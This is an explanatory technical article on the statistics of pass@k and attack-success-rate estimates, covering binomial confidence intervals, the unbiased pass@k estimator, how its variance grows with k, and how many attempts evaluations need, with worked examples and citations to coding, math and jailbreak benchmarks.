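# Measurement uncertainty in pass@k and per-problem success rates

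## What do pass@k and attack success rate measure?

Pass@k is the probability that a language model succeeds at a problem at least once in k independent attempts. Researchers use it mostly for programming and mathematics, where a model that fails on its first attempt may well succeed on a later one, and they usually average it over a benchmark's problems. Safety researchers call the same quantity the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the probability that at least one of N attempts to get a harmful reply from a model succeeds. Evaluators can't observe either probability directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of attempts at a limited number of problems. The error in that estimate carries over into anything they compute from it, such as a fitted curve or a forecast.

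### Attempts and success rates

An attempt is one independent try by the model (or by an attacker) at one problem, and it ends in success or failure. A problem is one item of a benchmark, such as a function to write, a theorem to prove or, in a jailbreak test, a harmful request that the model ought to refuse. Unit tests usually determine whether an attempt at a coding problem succeeds, and a proof checker does the same for formal proofs. For jailbreaks, a judge (often another language model) determines success by labeling the reply harmful or harmless. An attempt can include many steps. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, they counted the model's entire back-and-forth with its code-editing tools as one attempt.

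Statisticians call a yes-or-no event of this kind a Bernoulli trial. Its only parameter is p_i, the true probability that one attempt at problem i succeeds. This per-problem success rate, which some papers write as pass_i@1, can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports three programming problems on which the model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The rate also depends on the model's settings, the prompt and the scorer, so a reported pass@k applies only to that combination. For one of the paper's smaller models, the best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

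Suppose an evaluator makes n_i attempts at problem i and c_i of them succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p_i, c_i follows the binomial distribution, and the natural estimate of p_i is the observed rate c_i/n_i. The variance of this estimate is p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. Its square root is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the whole measurement. With a true rate of 0.5 and 50 attempts, the standard error is about 0.07, so the count of successes is typically within three or four of 25.

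Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the independence assumption rules out methods that use earlier attempts to improve later ones, such as code repair guided by error messages or jailbreaks that adapt to the model's refusals. These methods have no fixed p_i to estimate.

### From one attempt to k attempts

The model fails all k attempts at problem i with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

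pass_i@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Ten attempts make success on the easiest of the three Codex problems practically certain and bring the middle one to about 0.84. The hardest reaches only 0.05, and needs roughly 140 attempts for an even chance. For a benchmark of P problems, pass@k is the mean of these values:

pass@k = (1/P) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

Brown and colleagues call pass@k "coverage", the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that expected coverage equals the average success rate within k attempts. They prefer the latter term because "coverage" suggests that a problem either is or is not solvable in k attempts, when each problem has some probability of being solved.

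Chen and colleagues took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and reported the fraction of problems for which any program passed. That fraction can have high variance, so Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and used an unbiased estimator, a formula that is right on average for any k up to the number of attempts.

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, not whether anyone can tell which one did. With a proof checker or a good test suite, a success that is present can nearly always be identified, but without one, pass@k can be much higher than the success rate of the answer finally chosen. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k for the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their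 methods for picking one final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Schaeffer and colleagues define ASR@N the same way as pass@k, except that it counts a successful attack on the i-th request instead of a solution to the i-th problem. In the jailbreak tests discussed below, each attempt applies a new random alteration to the request, so p_i averages over these alterations as well as the model's randomness. The formula for k attempts still holds as long as the alterations are drawn independently.

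### A running example

A small invented benchmark will serve for most of the calculations that follow. It has 100 problems. On 50 of them the model has a success rate of 0.5, and on the other 50 it has a success rate of 0.01. The evaluator makes 50 attempts at each problem, 5,000 in all, and does not know the rates. The true values are:

| k | Easy problem (p = 0.5) | Hard problem (p = 0.01) | Benchmark pass@k |
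|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.096 | 0.547 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.395 | 0.697 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By k = 10, pass@k on the easy problems is already close to 1, so almost all further increase in the benchmark score comes from the hard problems. Fifty attempts also give the least information about these hard problems, because the model will fail all 50 on about 30 of them.

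Pass@k also has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Averaging the success rates first, to 0.255, and then putting that average into the formula for one problem would give a pass@50 of practically 1, when the true value is about 0.70. That method treats the benchmark as 100 problems of the same middling difficulty, but this benchmark has no problems of middling difficulty.

### The two data sets behind most of the literature

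Published work on pass@k at large k relies heavily on two collections of attempts from 2024. Both cover models that their developers have since replaced, so the scores don't show what current models can solve or resist. The collections are still useful for studying the measurement itself.

The first is Large Language Monkeys. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 independent attempts per problem on four benchmarks: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 formal proofs from MiniF2F-MATH, and the competitive programming problems of CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite they stopped at 250 attempts per problem to save money. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families, and most were small even by the standards of the time. Some gains were very large, such as Pythia-160M's rise on MATH from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but no Pythia model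 solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. The data are public, and Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry for them lists 525 items, with every sample marked correct or incorrect.

The second collection comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text, and up to 7,200 for images and audio. They reported an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 text attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% at 100 attempts, and 0.6% when they made each request once in its plain wording. They stopped attempting a request after its first success, so the number of attempts differs greatly between requests.

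Later papers do not always describe this second collection accurately. Kazdan and colleagues, who reuse it, say that the requests come from AdvBench, which is a different set, and that each was attempted 10,000 times. Hughes and colleagues are the better authority because they are describing their own procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with theirs, describe the early stopping in the same way.

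For most models in both collections, the average success rate at k attempts follows −log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b), where a and b are positive constants that vary by model.

### What the score should stand for

Two evaluators with the same data may need different error bars because they want to estimate different quantities. One may want the model's score on these exact problems. In the running example, that score is 0.697, the model's average over the 100 problems if each p_i were measured perfectly. The other may want the score on the population that the problems represent. Suppose the 100 problems were drawn at random from a large pool, half easy and half hard. A second draw might well contain 55 easy problems and 45 hard ones, and the true pass@50 would then be 0.73 even though the model had not changed.

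*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST observes that evaluators often just average the question scores and may leave unclear which of the two they mean.

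Much of the statistical advice assumes that the goal is to estimate performance on a larger population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and recommends reporting the standard error beside every mean. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability and use the particular questions only to measure it. This seems right for most uses, though sometimes the questions don't come from a real larger population. Brown and colleagues used a random subset of 128 problems from the larger GSM8K test set, but Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 problems that were written by hand for the purpose. And a developer who wants to know whether a model will comply with a specific list of forbidden requests may care only about that list.

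Another target is the score at a larger k than anyone has tried. Companies serve hundreds of millions of users, who together can make far more attempts than an evaluator can. Kazdan and colleagues define the problem as predicting pass@k for k much larger than B/m, given a total budget of B attempts spread over m problems. With 50 attempts per problem, estimating pass@1,000 requires an assumption about how pass@k changes beyond k = 50. An evaluator may also want to combine this target with the previous one, for example by estimating the ASR at a million attempts over all requests of a certain kind.

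### Where the error comes from

Few attempts per problem produce within-problem error, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls prediction noise. The score changes when the same problems are run again with new random seeds. More attempts per problem reduce this noise.

Testing on few problems produces between-problem error, or data noise. This error is harder to notice because rerunning the same 100 problems never reveals it, and more attempts at them won't reduce it. An evaluator can only infer it from how much success rates differ between problems. The variances of the within-problem and between-problem errors add when the target is the score on the whole population of problems, but the between-problem part drops out when the target is the score on these exact problems.

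Faulty scoring causes a different kind of error, a consistent bias that can remain however much data is collected. Brown and colleagues found several examples in the benchmarks they used. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had test suites that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution, though the results looked similar without those problems. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected solutions that the data set lists as correct. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer key, and it was the only one of the 128 for which none of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts was marked correct.

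False positives from the judge inflate pass@k more as k grows, because pass@k needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand and the model always refuses a particular request, the judge will still record at least one jailbreak with probability 0.63 after 1,000 attempts, and almost certainly after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues manually reviewed every output their judge flagged, citing concerns about imperfect classifiers under repeated sampling.

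Extrapolation adds the risk that the statistical model is wrong. In a slightly altered version of the running example, the model can never solve 10 of the 50 hard problems and has a success rate of 0.0125 on each of the other 40. Pass@1 is still 0.255, and pass@50 falls only from 0.697 to 0.687, a difference that would be hard to detect with 50 attempts per problem. But at k = 1,000, the original benchmark's score is 1.00 and the altered one's is 0.90. An evaluator who fits a curve to the first 50 attempts chooses between such possibilities, knowingly or not, and a standard error computed under the chosen statistical model does not account for the chance that the choice was wrong.

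## How well do n attempts pin down one problem's success rate?

If p is a problem's true success rate, one attempt has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent attempts divides this by n. The standard error of the observed rate c/n is therefore

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end, which makes hard problems look well measured. In the running example, with 50 attempts per problem, the standard error is 0.071 on an easy problem and only 0.014 on a hard one. But 0.014 is more than the hard problem's entire success rate of 0.01. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error:

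SE/p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

By this measure, the easy problem has an error of 14% and the hard one an error of 141%. When successes are rare, the relative error depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. At p = 0.001, 10,000 attempts produce ten successes on average, and the relative error is still about 32%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 expected successes, or 100,000 attempts.

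Researchers normally plot power laws on a logarithmic scale, where the length of an error bar depends on the relative error. A small change dp in a rate changes its logarithm by dp/p, so the standard error of ln(c/n) is roughly the relative error of c/n. With a relative error of 32%, an error bar of 1.96 standard errors extends by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. At p = 0.1, 90 attempts are enough for an error bar of this length. The approximation fails when np is small, because c is then often zero and zero has no logarithm.

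### Why the textbook interval fails

A procedure for 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated measurements. Statisticians call the percentage it actually achieves its coverage (pass@k is also called "coverage", but that is a different quantity). The textbook 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Anthropic recommends this calculation for the mean score on a benchmark.

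The standard error formula requires p, which is unknown, so the evaluator has to use c/n instead. If all n attempts fail or all succeed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, at 0 or 1 respectively. With one, two or three successes in 50 attempts, the interval's lower end is negative.

In the running example, a hard problem has a 60.5% chance of producing no successes in 50 attempts, and whenever that happens the nominal 95% interval excludes the true rate. The interval contains the true rate only 39% of the time for hard problems, compared with about 94% for easy ones.

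More attempts improve the Wald interval's coverage, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage exactly for many combinations of n and p. For p = 0.005, coverage climbs to 0.945 at 591 attempts and then drops to 0.792 at 592. It drops because the interval from a single success extends up to about 2.96/n, which falls just short of 0.005 at n = 592. A single success has a probability of about 15% there, so coverage falls by about that much. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at n = 953 and drops to 0.852 at n = 954.

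Textbooks usually add a condition, such as that np and n(1 − p) should both be at least 5. Brown, Cai and DasGupta object that nobody can check this without knowing p, and that it doesn't guarantee good coverage. With p = 0.5 and n = 40, both quantities are 20 but coverage is only 0.919. They also prove that, with the threshold of 5, the worst-case coverage stays at or below 0.875 even as n goes to infinity.

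### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but does not put c/n into the standard error. It consists of every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated at that p. This condition is a quadratic in p, and solving it gives

[c/n + z²/(2n) ± z√((c/n)(1 − c/n)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

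The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the p at which c or more successes would have probability 0.025, and its upper limit is the p at which c or fewer would. In terms of the beta distribution, these are

- lower: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(c, n − c + 1), or 0 if c = 0
- upper: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(c + 1, n − c), or 1 if c = n.

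Its coverage is never below 95%, and the price is that it is often wider than necessary.

The Jeffreys interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(c + ½, n − c + ½), whose parameters are midway between those of the two beta distributions that Clopper–Pearson uses. By convention, the lower limit is 0 when c = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when c = n.

| Method | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 10,000 | Coverage at p = 0.01, n = 50 |
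|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.019 to 0.059 | −9.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 39% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.071 | 0.0035 to 0.105 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.071 | 0.0005 to 0.106 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.049 | 0.0022 to 0.090 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |

With one success, the three better methods give similar upper limits but widely different lower ones. For 1 success in 10,000 attempts, Wilson's lower limit is seven times Clopper–Pearson's. This difference is too small to notice on a linear axis, but it greatly changes the length of the error bar on a logarithmic one. Going from 1 success in 50 attempts to 1 in 10,000 lowers the Clopper–Pearson interval without making it narrower in relative terms, since the ratio of its upper limit to its lower limit is a little over 200 in both cases.

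Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for n up to 40. For larger n they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is the simplest to present. At the 95% level, it adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. In a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they found that Agresti–Coull has the greatest expected length of the alternatives they compared. The others are shorter than the Wald interval except when p is near 0 or 1.

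Those recommendations suit moderate rates better than very small ones. The 2001 paper notes that the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals dips sharply very close to 0 and 1, and proposes modified versions. If the true rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, just under Wilson's lower limit for 1 success in 10,000 attempts, about 16% of evaluations of that size still produce at least one success, and in every one of them the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true rate. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for an evaluator who needs a dependable lower limit on a rare success rate, although its interval is wider.

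### When the simple interval is good enough

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using normal-approximation intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small evaluations. They mainly study benchmarks of N questions, each answered once, but their simplest case treats every answer as a Bernoulli trial with the same success rate, so the same mathematics applies to N attempts at one problem. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at several values of N. At N = 100, the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well, even at small N.

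The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over rates from 0 to 1. It understates the shortfall near 0 and 1, where the failures are concentrated, because very few of the rates in the average are that close to the ends. For a problem the model rarely solves, the 39% in the table is a better guide.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. They still prefer the alternatives because it is hard to know beforehand how large N must be, and the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse at large N.

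The best defense of the simple interval comes from McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. They argue that an interval should be judged by its width relative to p as well as by its coverage. For p = 0.1 and n = 20, the Wilson interval has coverage of 95.7%, but its expected margin of error (half the width) is 1.32 times p, which they consider too wide to be of practical use. They suggest a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. If r is that margin, the Wald formula gives the required number of attempts as

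n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p).

For r = 0.5, this comes to about 1,500 attempts at p = 0.01 and 15,000 at p = 0.001, or roughly 15 expected successes in either case. At those sample sizes, the Wald interval's coverage is around 93%, and all four methods compared (Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull) perform similarly. On this view, no interval would be of much use in most cases where the Wald interval breaks down.

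This seems right for someone who can choose n after a reasonable guess at p. Under a stricter requirement, the methods differ again. McGrath and Burke found that at p = 0.01, Wilson needs 2,600 attempts and Wald 8,000 to keep coverage within one percentage point of 95% and the relative margin at or below 0.5 for that n and every larger one. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts at every problem also can't discard the hard problems for having imprecise estimates, since those problems determine pass@k at large k. Whether a sample is large enough depends on how many successes and failures it contains, so 10,000 attempts with one success are still a small sample.

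### Zero successes

If the success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After n attempts without a success, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 50 attempts, the rule gives 0.06, and the exact figure is 0.058. Clopper–Pearson's 0.071 is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Similarly, a problem with success rate p needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is about 300 for the hard problems.

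The observed rate can only be a multiple of 1/n, so 1/n is the resolution limit of the measurement. In the running example, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.02, twice the true rate of a hard problem. About 30 of the 50 hard problems will have an estimate of 0, about 15 an estimate of 0.02, and the remaining four or five something higher. No single estimate can equal the true rate of 0.01, although the average over all 50 is correct in expectation. An evaluator who drops the problems with no successes, perhaps because they don't fit on a logarithmic plot, gets an average estimate of 0.025 for the rest, which is 2.5 times the true rate.

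A count of zero does not show that success is impossible. The altered benchmark described earlier, in which the model can never solve 10 of the 50 hard problems, would produce about 31 problems without a success, compared with 30 for the original. Chance alone moves this count by three or four. With 500 attempts per problem, the original would usually have no such problems and the altered one would have ten. Even then, those ten might have success rates of one in a million rather than zero, since for any number of attempts, some rates are too small to distinguish from zero.

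Other evidence can sometimes explain why every attempt failed. For the GSM8K problem with the wrong answer key, 10,000 failures alone show only that the rate of being marked correct is below 0.0003, but the error in the key explains why the attempts failed.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also note that when a model has no successes, the estimated standard error is zero but the true success rate may not be. They still use Wald intervals to count the tasks on which a fine-tuned model's success rate differs significantly from its base model's. When the base model never solves a task, it therefore adds nothing to the width of the interval. Suppose one model succeeds in 0 of 20 attempts and the other in 4 of 20. The Wald interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value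 of 0.11. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, so the strength of the evidence is probably somewhere between what the two methods suggest, but it is still weak evidence of a real change.

### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods combine the counts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the evaluation. The usual choice is a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), because the updated distribution (the posterior) is then simply Beta(a + c, b + n − c). Its mean is

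(a + c)/(a + b + n).

The prior thus has the same effect as a earlier successes and b earlier failures. The uniform prior has a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½. With plenty of successes and failures the choice hardly matters, but with none it matters a lot. After 0 successes in 50 attempts:

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.019 | 0.057 |
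| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.0098 | 0.038 |
| Beta(0.1, 1), weighted towards zero | 0.0020 | 0.011 |

After 25 successes in 50 attempts, the same three priors give means of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. When c = 0, the mean is roughly a/n, so a tenfold difference in a produces a tenfold difference in the estimate. The data aren't enough to tell which estimate is right.

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the benchmark results rather than prior beliefs determine the error bars. They also tested this prior on simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that the intervals' coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation, which is a weak standard for hard problems. A uniform prior is also a fairly strong assumption about hard problems, because it assigns only a 1% probability to success rates below 0.01, where many of the problems that matter at large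 k may lie.

The choice of prior matters even more when judging whether a problem is impossible. Any beta prior assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly 0, so no number of failures can make that rate likely. Kazdan and colleagues likewise assume that every problem's success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an evaluator instead starts with a 50% chance that the problem is impossible. If the other 50% is spread uniformly over rates from 0 to 1, 50 failures in 50 attempts raise the probability of impossibility to 98%. If the only alternative is a rate of exactly 0.01, the same failures raise it to only 62%.

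Small distortions on single problems also add up over a benchmark. Across the 50 hard problems of the running example, the posterior means average 0.020 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.029 under the uniform prior, when the true rate is 0.010. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success to each problem, which is harmless for one error bar, but over 50 problems it adds 25 successes to the 25 the evaluator would expect to observe. One remedy is to learn the prior from all the problems together, as the beta-binomial model does.

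## How does the uncertainty of pass@k change with k?

After c successes in n attempts at a problem, the obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed rate into the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This plug-in estimate is too low on average for every k above 1, even though c/n itself is right on average. The reason is that 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, meaning that its curve rises steeply near zero and then flattens. An observed rate that is slightly too high therefore adds less to the estimate than an equally large error in the other direction takes away. The average shortfall is approximately

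k(k − 1)·p(1 − p)^(k−1)/(2n).

While kp is small, the bias of the plug-in estimate grows roughly with the square of k but shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. For a hard problem in the running example (p = 0.01, n = 50), the plug-in estimate of pass@10 averages 0.088 when the true value is 0.096, and the estimate of pass@50 averages 0.273 when the true value is 0.395.

Chen and colleagues object to the plug-in estimate because it makes comparisons unfair when evaluations use different numbers of attempts. If the evaluator makes 200 attempts at the hard problem instead of 50, the average plug-in estimate of pass@50 rises from 0.273 to 0.359, even though the model is the same.

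### The unbiased estimator

Chen and colleagues' estimator considers every possible subset of k attempts out of the n and takes the share of subsets that contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) subsets, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

This estimate is right on average because any k of the n attempts, chosen before looking at the results, include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over all such subsets therefore has this same expected value, even though the subsets overlap, because the expectation of an average doesn't depend on independence.

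The binomial distribution gives the same answer. Because C(n, c)·C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = C(n − k, c), the expected share of subsets without a success is

Σ C(n − k, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c) = (1 − p)^k · Σ C(n − k, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−k−c),

where c runs from 0 to n − k. The last sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, so it equals 1 and leaves (1 − p)^k.

The plug-in estimate is the chance of finding a success in k draws *with* replacement from the n results, so the same failure can come up several times. Suppose 1 of 50 attempts succeeded. A random subset of 10 attempts includes the successful one with probability 10/50, so the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 0.20, and the plug-in estimate is 0.18. At k = 50, the only subset is the full set of attempts, so the unbiased estimate is 1, while the plug-in estimate is 0.64.

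Both the proof and the formula assume n independent attempts with the same p. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes the practice of using the number of test cases run on a single program as n, which violates this assumption. Attempts by agents can also affect one another through their environment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset their simulated business systems before every attempt so that database changes don't carry over from one attempt to another.

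Computing the binomial coefficients directly causes numerical trouble, as *CodeGen* (2022) notes. With 10,000 attempts and k = 5,000, C(n, k) has about 3,000 digits, and standard floating-point numbers stop at about 300. The factorials mostly cancel, which leaves a product of c ordinary fractions:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = Π (1 − k/i), for i from n − c + 1 to n.

The Python function printed in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware-design code, computes this product, but first returns 1 whenever n − c is smaller than k. This early return is correct when k is at most n. But the function never checks that condition, so for 50 failures in 50 attempts it returns a pass@100 of 1. Anyone reusing the function would need to add that check.

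Removing the bias increases the variance. The increase is large when k is close to n, although Chen and colleagues describe it as slight. For the hard problem at k = n = 50, the standard error is 0.49 for the unbiased estimate and 0.34 for the plug-in one. The plug-in estimate also has the smaller root-mean-square error, which includes the bias (0.37 against 0.49), so it is the better guess for a single hard problem. In an average over problems, random errors partly cancel but the bias remains, so the unbiased estimate is more accurate for averages over nine or more problems like this one. The tradeoff is unavoidable because no other function of c is unbiased for every p.

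### How the standard error grows

Write h(c) for the unbiased estimate after c successes. Its variance is the average of h(c)² minus the square of its mean:

Var = Σ h(c)²·C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c) − [1 − (1 − p)^k]²,

with c running from 0 to n. Kazdan and colleagues work out the two ends of the range in a lemma. At k = 1 the variance is p(1 − p)/n, the familiar variance of an observed rate. At k = n it is

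(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n).

When k = n, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so its variance is that of a single yes-or-no event.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same sum and also give a second form that makes the dependence on k easier to understand. They state it for pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which evaluators of agents use as a measure of reliability. Exchanging p and 1 − p turns it into the variance for pass@k:

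Var = Σ w(r)·[(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k.

Here w(r) = C(k, r)·C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k) is the probability that two random subsets of k attempts share exactly r attempts. Two subsets that share no attempts are independent, so they add nothing to the variance. The average overlap is k²/n attempts, so as k grows, the subsets contain more of the same information.

Fifty attempts contain about 10 billion subsets of ten, but at most five of these can be chosen without overlap. On the hard problem, averaging the results of five separate groups of ten would give a standard error of 0.132, and using all 10 billion subsets lowers it only to 0.129. In general, the variance of the estimate that uses all subsets is at most k/n times the variance of a single group of k attempts. Each group either contains a success or doesn't, so its variance is at most ¼, and the standard error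 of the estimate is at most ½√(k/n).

A simpler approximation multiplies the standard error of c/n by the slope of the pass@k curve, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1):

SE ≈ k(1 − p)^(k−1)·√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the hard problem with 50 attempts, the values are:

| k | True pass@k | Average plug-in estimate | Exact SE of unbiased estimate | First-order SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
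| 10 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 25 | 0.222 | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.273 | 0.489 | 0.430 |

On a hard problem, the standard error grows 35-fold between k = 1 and k = 50, but as a percentage of pass@k it changes little, from 141% to 124%. When kp is small, pass@k is approximately kp, so raising k increases pass@k and its standard error by similar factors. On an easy problem, the standard error instead falls from 0.071 at k = 1 to 0.002 at k = 10, because ten attempts will almost certainly include a success whether p is 0.4 or 0.6.

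The first-order approximation treats the pass@k curve as a straight line over the range in which c/n is likely to fall. This is accurate when k²p/n is well below 1. At p = 0.1 and k = n = 50, that quantity is 5, and the approximation gives a standard error of 0.012 when the exact value is 0.072. For k above 1, the approximation is always too low because it equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest standard error that any unbiased estimator could have. A computer can calculate the exact sum in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use the approximation except for rough planning.

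Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, use the first-order formula to argue that pass@k gives steadier scores than single attempts when developers track a model during training. They calculate that the variance of pass@k estimated from n attempts is k²(1 − p)^(2(k−1))/n times the variance of a single attempt's outcome. This factor can exceed 1, although they present it as a drastic reduction. For the hard problem with k = 10 and n = 50, it is about 1.7, so pass@10 from 50 attempts is noisier in absolute terms than pass@1 from a single attempt.

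The comparison also uses more attempts for pass@k than for pass@1. If both use all n attempts, the first-order formula gives pass@16, the version Wang and colleagues tested, a smaller standard error only on problems with a success rate above roughly 0.17. Their results are mixed. They used a rank correlation to measure how consistently a model's scores rose during training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, switching to pass@16 raised the correlation on MATH from 0.66 to 0.81 and on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 0.27 to 0.61, but lowered it on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.66 and on another programming benchmark, MBPP, from 0.82 to 0.78.

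### Choosing n for a given k

At k = 1, the standard error is largest for problems with a success rate of 0.5. As k grows, the success rate with the largest standard error falls. Under the first-order formula, it is p = 1/(2k), where the model has roughly a 40% chance of solving the problem within k attempts. At k = n, the exact value is the rate at which this chance is 50%, or about 0.69/n. For n = 50 that is 0.014, which explains why pass@k is estimated so poorly at k = n for the hard problems in the running example.

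The largest possible standard error on one problem depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to k. For k of about 10 or more, the approximate values are:

| Attempts | Worst success rate | Expected successes at that rate | Largest SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | 0.69/k | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| n = 2k | 0.58/k | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| n = 4k | 0.53/k | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| n = 10k | 0.51/k | 5.1 | 0.14 |
| n = 100k | 0.50/k | 50 | 0.04 |

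A guaranteed standard error of 0.1 takes about 19k attempts, and one of 0.05 takes about 74k.

Common practice is far below this. *CodeGen* made 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100, so n was sometimes only 2k. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, recommend n of at least 2k to 4k. They were comparing ways of generating text with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. To check that their scores were stable, they calculated the largest 95% margin of error that a limited number of attempts could cause, assuming that every problem in a benchmark has the worst possible success rate:

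| Benchmark | Problems | n = 128, k = 32 | n = 32, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±1.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±3.4 points | ±5.0 points |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 | ±7.9 points | not reported |

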